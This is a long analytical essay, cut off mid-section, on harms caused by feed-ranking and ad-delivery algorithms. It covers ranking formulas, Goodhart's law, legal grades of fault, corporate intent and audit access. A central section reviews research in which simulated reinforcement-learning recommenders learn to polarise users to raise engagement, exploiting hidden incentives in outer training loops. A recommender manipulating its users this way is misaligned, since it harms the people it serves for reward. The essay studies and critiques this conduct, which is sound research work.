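# Intended and emergent harm from platform ranking algorithms, and what each means for audit and accountability

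## How a feed is ranked, and what makes a harm intended, foreseen or emergent

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large stock and ranks them for a particular user, usually without a request. Social networks, video and music services, online shops and advertising systems all use them. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media companies adopted the technique in the 2010s, partly because feeds held more posts than users could keep up with. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it.

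Critics blame ranking systems for discrimination, political distortion and damage to young users. People who agree that a harm occurred often disagree about its cause. Some say the company's managers, who sell attention, accept the harm or even use it to get more. Others point to the optimisation process, which searches for whatever keeps people clicking and can produce results that no manager asked for. The difference matters to courts, which usually ask what a defendant meant or knew, and to auditors, who can see a feed's contents from outside but can learn very little about anyone's reasons.

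An *intended* harm is one the operator aims at, either as an end or as a means. A *foreseen* harm is one the operator does not aim at but knows or expects will follow from its choices. An *emergent* harm arises from optimisation, or from its interaction with users, without anyone having chosen or specified it. Applying these terms to a feed requires knowing which parts of it people decide.

### From a stock of posts to an ordered feed

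A large platform has far too many posts to score each one whenever somebody opens the app, so a quick first pass narrows them to a few hundred candidates. The description that X (2026) publishes with the code for its "For You" feed lists two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search of the wider platform. In that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Engineers choose the sources and write the filters, which drop old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The networks learn from data what counts as a good match.

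A model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions. X's model predicts fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Engineers decide which actions to predict and what data to train on. The model learns the rest, and X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". According to Narayanan, most platforms make these predictions in roughly the same way, based on how similar users behaved towards similar posts.

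Such a model can pick up patterns that nobody programmed into it. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service was showing them film thumbnails built around minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan explains that both can be true, because viewing habits carry enough information about race for a system to sort people along racial lines without being given their race.

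People come back in at the next step. The platform multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of like × probability of like) + (weight of comment × probability of comment) + …

This weighted sum is the *ranking formula*, and people set the weights by hand. X gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares and negative ones to blocks, mutes and reports. The system then applies other hand-made adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the feed, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

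An invented example shows how much turns on the weights. Suppose a platform predicts three actions for two posts.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 | Score with weights 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

With the heavier weights on comments and shares, B scores almost twice as high as A. With the lighter weights, A scores slightly higher. If comments and shares carry the same weight *w* and a like counts as 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.015*w* and B scores 0.04 + 0.04*w*, so B ranks above A when *w* is greater than 2.4. Real weights can be far above such a threshold; Facebook at one time counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like.

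Nobody at this company chose post B, and quite possibly nobody there has read it, but somebody did choose the weights. If A is a holiday photograph and B is a quarrel about vaccines, then weights of 15 and 30 favour quarrels over photographs, whether or not whoever chose them thought of them that way. The ranking also depends on how users have behaved in the past. B has a comment probability of 0.03 because people like this user have argued under similar posts.

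### Launching a change

Platforms change the weights over time, and they usually decide on a change by running an *A/B test*. The platform gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one and compares, for instance, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. If the results are acceptable, the platform launches the change. Some of this runs automatically, but people still choose which figures to watch, for how long, and how large a drop in one of them will block a change.

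Those choices can weaken a safety measure. According to Narayanan, in early 2021 Facebook trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that people considered "bad for the world", and used it to demote them. The first version reduced the reach of objectionable content, but users also opened the app less often. People at the company then chose to demote such posts less strongly, and Facebook deployed that weaker version.

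A/B tests also miss some effects. Most are too short to detect slow ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which it could learn only from an unusually long test. Harm to a whole society is even harder to detect, because the comparison assumes that changing one group's feed doesn't affect the other group. If a ranking change coarsens political debate, the control group is exposed to the coarser debate too, so the measured difference between the groups may be near zero.

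A long run of small launches, each approved because engagement went up a little, is also a slow optimisation, in which the company selects changes through its own approval procedure. The product can end up in a state that nobody would have proposed as a single change, even though a named person approved every launch.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

*Engagement* means measurable user activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Companies rank by it because it provides feedback on every post within seconds. They may want revenue, contented users or even a healthier public, but software can't use those goals directly to decide which of three hundred posts to put first. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its operator wants.

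In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and the proxies used to rank a feed tend to fail in the same way, for two reasons. First, the ranking picks the highest-scoring items, which include a disproportionate share of those that score well for the wrong reasons. Second, people who make posts notice what does well and make more of it.

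Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, a proxy for interest that creators could exploit with lurid thumbnails. Clickbait became ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to expected watch time, which is also a proxy. Advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus have a similar origin. So few people click on any advertisement that one can succeed if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the data don't record the disgust of the others. Narayanan thinks optimisation almost certainly produced these advertisements, though he adds that advertisers have learned to exploit it. The harm was emergent when the platform's optimisation first produced it, but advertisers now cause it deliberately.

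A company has every reason to fix a proxy that hurts its business as well as its users, as when extra notifications drive people away within a year. But when a feed keeps people coming back to something they later regret, the company benefits while users are harmed. That kind of emergent harm can last long after everyone has noticed it.

### Grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, ranks four states of mind. A person acts *purposely* towards a result when causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is "practically certain". A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross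 lapse. Liability without any fault ranks below these four, and the code accepts it where a legislature plainly meant to impose it. Platform cases are mostly civil and use other wording, but the same order applies.

Intended harm corresponds to purpose. It includes harm used as a means, so a manager who promotes divisive posts because quarrels bring people back intends the quarrels. Foreseen harm covers both knowledge and recklessness, since an operator may expect a harm without being practically certain of it. Emergent harm involves negligence, the lowest level of fault, if a competent operator would have looked for the danger, and no fault if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

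A harm can change category over time. Suppose the company with posts A and B launches the weights 1, 15 and 30 in January to encourage conversation. In April an analyst finds that the change has pushed abusive arguments to the top of millions of feeds, and writes a memo. The company keeps the weights. The software and the damage are the same in May as in February, but the harm has gone from emergent to foreseen. The Model Penal Code makes knowledge somewhat easier to prove at this later stage. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. This rule applies to existing facts rather than future results, and harm that is already under way is arguably an existing fact.

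A rule that punishes companies only for harms they knew about would therefore give them a reason not to measure harm. A negligence rule partly removes that reason by also covering harms the company should have known about. All these rules are forms of *fault-based accountability*, in which liability depends on what the company intended, knew or should have known. Under *outcome-based accountability*, a company's duties depend on the effects of its system, regardless of what it intended or knew.

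### The company, the optimiser and the audience

The *incentive view* holds that the operator's interests and decisions best explain platform harm. It starts from revenue. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *Recommender systems and algorithms* that a service funded by advertising has an incentive to increase engagement, above all time online, and that this can lead it to promote content for engagement instead of quality. The second premise is that the operator controls the ranking, because it picks the objective, the weights and the test that a change must pass. The third is that operators who have to choose between safety and profit tend to choose profit. The computer scientist Laura Edelson comes close to this in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, where she argues that feeds are like cars in that business models drive the design,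 and the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable. If all this holds, the remedy is to change what companies gain or lose by their decisions.

Most of the dispute is about how closely profit and harm are linked. Facebook's weakened demotion model is good evidence that they sometimes are. But Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that optimising content often does not translate directly into revenue, that subscription services need to keep people for the long term, and that some operators, such as news publishers, may not run recommenders for money at all.

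On the *optimisation view*, the process itself explains the harm, whatever the operator wants. The first premise is that someone has to specify an objective, and nobody knows how to specify the right one. Stray and colleagues raise this problem with critics of engagement by asking what a social media recommender should optimise instead. The other premises are that a strong optimiser will find high-scoring results its designers did not foresee, and that users and creators keep adapting to it. The view concludes that even a well-meaning operator would get harmful results. Narayanan, who is sympathetic, compares platforms to road networks, in which a new road can slow traffic, and thinks engineers have "very little" control over their algorithms' effects on the world.

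His own explanation for that lack of control, however, partly supports the incentive view. He traces it to the convictions among Facebook's engineers that the system should be neutral between kinds of content and that the algorithm knows best what users want. Both are policies, and people could have adopted others. Optimisation may well explain why a particular harm appeared, but it does much less to explain why a company that has measured the harm still has so few means of reducing it.

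According to the *demand explanation*, most of the harm would remain without the ranking, because people come to a platform with existing tastes and grievances and would find and share the content that others call harmful anyway. Stray and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate the effects of a recommender from the effects of what users create, watch and share across several platforms. The explanation's weak point is its assumption that people want what they watch. Somebody may dwell on an angry video tonight and regret it tomorrow, but a system trained on dwelling records only the time spent watching, not the regret. Narayanan rejects the choice between algorithm and audience, and regards most of the familiar complaints about platforms as products of the two together.

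Incentives, optimisation and audience demand can all contribute to the same harm, so it is useful to ask what would change it. A platform with the same software but no advertisers should cause less harm if incentives are the main cause, and about the same if optimisation is. Replacing the ranking with a newest-first list tests the demand explanation, but imperfectly, because such a list also favours accounts that are already popular and so does not show what an audience would choose on its own.

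### Beer's maxim

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisations, used to say that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw little point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. On this view, if a feed reliably spreads outrage, that is its purpose, whatever the platform says about "bringing people together".

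The main objection is that the maxim treats every side effect as a purpose. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title abbreviates the maxim, gives the example of the New York bus system, which carries passengers and emits carbon dioxide. Someone who could not tell which of these was the purpose would understand very little about buses. The maxim also lets whoever uses it choose which effect to call the purpose. A feed spreads outrage, reunites school friends and sells running shoes, and someone who already distrusts the company will choose outrage.

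Continuing to run a system with known outcomes seems to mean tacitly accepting them, but it does not follow that they are the system's real purpose, as one of the commenters Alexander quotes claims in a narrower defence of the idea. On the scale of fault, accepting a known outcome counts as knowledge or recklessness, which can be grave without being purpose. One test for purpose is whether the operator would be disappointed if the effect went away and everything else stayed the same. The bus company would be delighted to lose the carbon dioxide. Narayanan's account suggests that when Facebook weakened its demotion model, the company wanted the lost visits back and had no attachment to the bad posts themselves. That makes the remaining harm foreseen, and it would have been intended only if somebody had picked the bad posts *in order to* get the visits.

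Beer's maxim is better as advice about evidence. An investigator can learn more from what a system does over the years, including what its operators repair and what they leave alone, than from a mission statement. Alexander accepts that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider the hypothesis that it has another purpose. He objects to treating that hypothesis as settled before anyone has investigated.

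### Intention without an intending employee

A company of many thousands may do something that none of its employees intended. One team chose the weights, another trained the model, a third ran the test, and the analyst who saw the damage reported to a fourth. English law has traditionally looked for a senior person who represents the company's "directing mind and will" and attributed that person's state of mind to the company. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) that this approach fails when knowledge is scattered among employees below board level or when automated processes do the work. She quotes an older complaint that the theory works best in small firms with one boss, where it is least needed.

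American law reaches further down the corporate hierarchy but still requires a human mental state. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that its main doctrine defines a company's mental state through the mental states of its employees, so it cannot help when an automated system did the "thinking". According to Corporate Crime Reporter's summary in *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is stored on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. The part about knowledge looks too generous to plaintiffs unless it is narrowed, because a platform's logs contain, in principle, evidence of countless correlations that no person has ever computed.

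Bant instead looks for a company's intention in its systems, policies and practices, which in her view embody that intention and are not just evidence of it. Her example is a cook who follows what he calls a cake recipe and produces pancakes. The first few times may be a mistake, but if he keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the results, he means to make pancakes, whatever he calls the recipe. Recklessness can show itself in the same way, when a system keeps causing harm and the company neither audits nor repairs the system.

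For a ranking formula this gives a sensible answer in part. A company that puts a weight of 15 on comments intends to get comments, and no court should need to find the engineer who typed the number. Harm is more difficult. Bant would let a court find that a company specifically intended a result if its system is apt to produce that result and "always or usually" does so. Buses always emit carbon dioxide, so unless "apt" carries a good deal of weight the objection to Beer's maxim returns. Many of the harms people attribute to feeds also fall on a minority of users, which makes "usually" hard to satisfy. Her account of recklessness fits them better, because it needs only an obvious risk, or repeated damage, and an unreasonable decision to carry on. (Whether a learned system could have intentions of its own is a separate question, and one that simulations are better placed to approach.)

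### What an auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. Companies may audit themselves or hire outside firms, and regulators, journalists and academics may audit them uninvited. What an auditor can establish depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *black-box* access, where the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs, from *white-box* access to the full inner workings of a model, with intermediate levels between them. It also describes *outside-the-box* access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations.

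Posts A and B show what each sort of material is good for.

| Access | What the auditor learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | B appears above A | Whether the weights or the predictions put it there |
| Code, including the weights | A comment counts fifteen times as much as a like | Which posts the model expects to draw comments |
| Training data and logs | Which posts drew comments, from whom, and what users did next | Whether anyone at the company looked |
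| Internal documents | Who proposed the weights, what the tests found, which alternatives the company turned down | Whether the file is complete and its authors were right |

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum because it lets auditors test the finished system directly, whereas the same training data or code can yield many models that behave differently. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and developers who learn what the tests are can adjust the outputs to pass. The case for relying on outputs alone is even weaker for feeds than for chatbots. A common method is the *sock-puppet audit*, in which automated accounts pose as users and record what the system recommends. With this method, the auditor cannot submit an arbitrary post to the ranking model and see its score, and a scripted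 account may behave unlike any real person.

Published code is of limited help in working out how a feed is ranked. Twitter released parts of its ranking code in 2023, but Sol Messing judged it highly redacted and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released a new version on 20 January 2026. The accompanying description gives the ranking formula, including which actions count for and against a post, but not the values of the weights. Without them, a reader cannot tell which of two posts would rank higher.

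The two groups largely agree on intent. Cen and Alur state that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, and that even the trained model reveals little about how its makers reasoned. Casper and colleagues value outside-the-box access partly because it lets auditors trace a problem to a decision somebody made. An outside audit can thus show that a harm exists and, if well designed, that the ranking contributes to it. But the evidence for whether the harm was foreseen or emergent is mostly in memos, test results and launch decisions, which outsiders seldom get. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for audits, cites earlier work that identifies insufficient access as the main vulnerability of algorithm auditing. Much of what Narayanan could say about Facebook's weights came from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked.

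## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A researcher who simulates both a recommender and its users has all the access that platform auditors lack. The researcher can inspect the reward, the training method and the users' tastes, and no manager's motives could explain the result. If such a recommender starts changing its users in harmful ways that nobody asked for, it is the clearest case for the optimisation view. Several research groups have produced such results since 2020.

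### Why a longer horizon pays

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which software learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over many steps. For a recommender the reward is usually some form of engagement, and the total is

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next click matters, and engineers call the system *myopic*.

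Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of the left-wing articles she sees and 10 per cent of the right-wing ones. Suppose also, as an invented figure, that every right-wing article annoys her enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth, up to a ceiling of 0.75. A myopic recommender compares 0.40 with 0.10 and always shows her left-wing articles, which brings 12 clicks on average over 30 recommendations. A recommender rewarded for the whole series gets more clicks by annoying her first. Seven right-wing articles bring only 0.7 clicks, but they push her to the ceiling, and the remaining 23 left-wing articles then bring about 17. Showing even one right-wing article first loses 0.3 clicks but adds 0.04 to each later left-wing recommendation, so eight of those make up the loss. In an endless series, showing it increases the discounted total of clicks whenever the discount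 factor γ is above about 0.88.

The incentive exists only if recommendations can change users and some kinds of user engage more than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that the second condition often holds because a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A myopic system can still change users as a by-product, but it has no direct incentive to make them more engaged, because the benefit comes in later rewards, which its training ignores.

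### Short-sighted learners and the outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether short-sighted training really keeps a system from changing its users to improve its score. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at prediction, by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by altering the tastes of those who stay. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. They call an incentive *hidden* when it exists but the training method does not lead the learner to act on it.

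They built two very simple tests. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying at the next step, so a learner can accept a bad score now to get an easy one later. In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Steady cooperation therefore averages 0 a round and steady defection averages −0.5. With γ set to 0, a learner that works as designed should defect.

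Ordinary training passed both tests, since each update used only the current error or reward. Krueger and colleagues then added *meta-learning*, in which an outer loop adjusts the learners that an inner loop trains. Their version ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, even though the researchers had not changed the performance measure. A learner that happens to cooperate leaves itself in a better position for the next round, so it scores well when the outer loop compares results, and the outer loop copies it.

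Even without an outer loop, setting γ = 0 did not reliably prevent cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Because the learner mostly repeated its last move, its data contained few cases of defection after cooperation, which made cooperation look better than it was.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's investment goes to the next one. It reduced failures in both tests to nearly the ordinary level. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where users grew more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top and used the service more or less often depending on how well it suited them. There the outer loop made predictions more accurate and also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among learners with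 more than 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can exploit its audience. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the news service. They found that a change of training method can increase them.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a system with an explicitly long horizon. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to later clicks, and finally to the reward. A system can learn *user tampering* wherever that path exists and changing the user raises the expected reward. By their definition, a system actually exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

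Their simulation had three news sources (left, centre and right), 30 recommendations per user and one point for every click. Five users differed in how likely they were to click on each source:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

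In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each article a left- or right-wing user received from the opposing side raised their probability of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 0.75. They based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, so it had no information about politics. It used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first.

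The learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the series, the recommender tried different sources and so learned which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although the user clicked on few of them. In the second half, it showed the newly polarised user articles from their own side. The centrist, whom the rule could not polarise, got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training, and retraining repeatedly produced much the same policy.

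A crude alternative earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first third of the series and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, since the learner settled on tampering when a safer policy was available for a similar reward. It also means that an operator who knew about the problem could have avoided it at little cost, and an operator who knows that and does nothing has a weak excuse. (The random phase polarises users a little too, by accident, which probably explains part of its success.)

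The simulation shows that a recommender that learns will find a way to change its users if one exists. It is much weaker evidence that real users can be changed in this way, because the programmers supplied the only way in which the simulated users could change. An operator could also build in the manipulation on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to shift users' political beliefs. The feeds that result from such intended manipulation might look much like those that result from the accidental kind.

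### Estimating the shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors propose that operators predict how a new recommender would change people before they launch it. The operator trains a model on past records of what users saw and chose, to predict how their preferences tend to move. The operator then runs the new recommender on these modelled users and compares the resulting shifts with those it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues try two standards of safety: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if the recommendations were random, which they call the natural shift.

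A system's two scores are how much the user would have valued the same items with the preferences in each safe version. A system that has greatly changed its users' preferences scores badly, because its recommendations suit only the changed preferences. In penalised training, the reward includes these two scores as well as engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences |
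|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system gained 31 per cent in engagement over the myopic one and shifted users' tastes into a small part of the possible range. The myopic system shifted them in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is a 30 per cent fall, which a company that sells attention would notice. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on modelled users instead of the "real" simulated ones, as an actual platform would have to.

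The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. Deciding what counts as safe is a harder problem. Random recommendations also change people, and if users shown a random feed would drift towards the political right, a system penalised for departing from that drift would encourage it. Someone at the company has to judge which influences on a person are acceptable when choosing any baseline.

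A penalty for harm can also fail completely if it assumes that users' tastes are fixed. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users who reject its suggestions may find such items elsewhere. The platform maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ is the weight it gives to safety. If tastes never change, the probability of harm is a fixed fraction of the probability that the user rejects the suggestions. More clicks then always mean less harm, so the best policy is to show the most clickable items whatever λ is, and adding the penalty doesn't change the feed. If recommendations can change tastes, that policy may lead users towards harmful material, and the operator can't detect this from the penalty.

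### Intent without a mind

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, without offering a single definition. *Incentive* is whether influencing people would have raised the system's reward in training, and *intent* is whether the system reliably acts on such an incentive. *Covertness* is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is whether they end up worse off.

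On their account, which makes no claim about consciousness, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as carrying out "a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects an objective. This is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation made once during random exploration. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering uses the same kind of comparison. Their recommender meets the definition because it showed opposing articles to partisans, whom the articles affected, but not to the centrist, who was unaffected.

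A stricter definition reviewed by Carroll and colleagues is modelled on criminal law and requires that the system foresee the result. The Q-learning recommender stored estimates of future reward for different counts of articles and clicks. Nothing in those estimates represents a polarised person, so it is doubtful that the recommender foresaw the polarisation it reliably produced.

Neither answer settles what the operator intended or is responsible for. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not release its designers from responsibility. Even if a system "intends" to polarise users, the harm may still be emergent from the company's point of view. Attributing the software's intent to the company would require a further legal step, such as the one Diamantis proposes.

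### A fixed formula and real people

Feeds can push people towards extremes without any planning. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking that only adds up points. Each click on an article adds one point to its popularity, and a like or share adds a further η points. A second setting, λ, controls how separate the rankings are for left, centre and right users.

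The researchers first measured how 432 people behaved when shown randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event. People clicked slightly more on higher-placed articles and preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those at either political extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others. The researchers fed these figures into a simulation and then let 1,534 other participants use rankings that changed in response to their clicks. One version had η and λ set to 0, while the other had separate rankings and η set to 100.

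In the version with separate rankings and heavy rewards for engagement, clicks on extreme articles from the user's own side rose by about 20 per cent, mostly displacing clicks on centrist ones. This happened because the most partisan users liked and shared more, which pushed their favourite articles to the top, where milder users on the same side then found them. Across four topics and two versions, the simulated and measured levels of extremism correlated at 0.88.

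This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but the experiment changed both settings together, so only the simulation separates their effects. An η of 100 is also far heavier than the thirtyfold weight Facebook once gave to reshares over likes. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on in a short paid task, which may not have affected their opinions. Still, the harm, if it is one, emerges from a formula with two numbers that somebody sets, without a long horizon or a learning system.

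### A platform populated by language models

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced human users with 500 software agents whose profiles were based on American election-survey respondents. They used a language model to determine what each agent would post and repost and whom it would follow. Over 10,000 steps the agents sorted themselves by party, and an index of this sorting corresponds to about 92 per cent of follows staying within a group. A tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan agents got slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

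Larooij and Törnberg's conclusion that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation is too strong given their set-up. Half of every agent's timeline consisted of highly reposted posts from accounts it did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking, even though nothing in it learned or personalised. Their chronological version, which replaced that half with recent posts, is the better test.

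Inequality in followers then fell sharply, from 0.83 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one account has all the followers. The most popular agent had 56 followers instead of 203. Party sorting did not improve, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. So the popularity ranking accounts for much of the inequality, while the demand explanation fits the sorting well. Another version, which favoured posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, reduced partisans' advantage but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

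How far these results apply to real users depends on whether language models imitate people or a stereotype of them. A model trained on many descriptions of American partisans may make its agents more tribal than the survey respondents they are based on. The sorting also appeared with two other language models, but all of them may share this bias. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, offers a partial check. It simulated 13,835 agents and tested three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. One of these, adding news to the feed, had also been studied with human subjects, and the simulated effects ran in the same direction with similar efficiency. Moving news up the feed worked best in the simulation, but the paper did not compare that result with human data. It recommends using such simulations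 to screen ideas before trials with people, which seems about right.

### Long horizons on live platforms

In *RecoMind* (2025), Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest wrote that large recommender systems still commonly trained on immediate feedback and that live reinforcement learning remained scarce. They used an existing model of users' next actions as a simulator and trained a recommender in it to maximise a weighted sum of predicted actions over a whole session. In a live test on a video streaming platform, the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent.

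Pinterest has since optimized its recommendations for engagement beyond a single session. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, wanted people to return more often, but return visits are rare, late and hard to credit to any one recommendation. They found that saving images and following long chains of related ones preceded a change from occasional to regular use, while shallow browsing often did not. Pinterest now rewards recommendations partly for what users do further along such a chain, or "rabbit hole", as its engineers call it. The company uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications, and it works with ordinary prediction models as well as reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the evidence linking deeper use to faster return is observational.

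*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou tested on a fifth of its short-video users in late 2024. The system rewarded long-term relationships between viewers and authors, and raised watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a test of a different reward, based on users' questionnaire answers, on 5.1 per cent of a video service's traffic. Training on those answers improved both users' stated satisfaction and watch time.

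People chose all of these horizons and rewards. Their reasons may be good, and Carroll and colleagues note that one original motive for long-term metrics was to reduce clickbait. But researchers have now published several warnings about what training on longer horizons can produce. If a company lengthens the horizon now and its users change in the way Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, it could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, even if nobody there wanted the result.

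Keeping the horizon short is only a partial defence, because retraining, tuning and A/B tests form an outer loop. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this loop could favour long-term manipulation even in systems built to predict the next click. How strongly it does so probably depends on how the tests are run. A company that reshuffles its users before each test does something close to context swapping, but if a test runs for months on the same people, each version benefits from any changes it has made in them.

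Higher watch time and retention cannot show whether any of this is happening, because both would rise whether recommendations suited people better or people had become easier to please. A company with a simulator like Pinterest's could test more directly by switching off the effect of earlier recommendations on the simulated users' responses, retraining the system and comparing the two policies. This would turn Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition into an audit. The test would miss any influence that the simulator does not model, and in *RecoMind* the description of a user's underlying interests stays fixed throughout a session.

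## Facebook's advertising system: discrimination that no advertiser requested

Simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allow. Facebook's advertising system works on real people, and anyone can test it by buying advertisements. Researchers who did so found that it steers job and housing ads towards one sex or race even when the advertiser asks to reach everybody. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

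### How an auction sorts people

An advertiser on Facebook supplies a picture and some text, then chooses an audience, a budget and an objective such as clicks. Whenever the platform has a free slot to show someone, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person, usually placing the bids on the advertisers' behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule for choosing the winner:

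total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants. It plays the same part as the predictions in a ranking formula, and Facebook's models estimate it from past behaviour.

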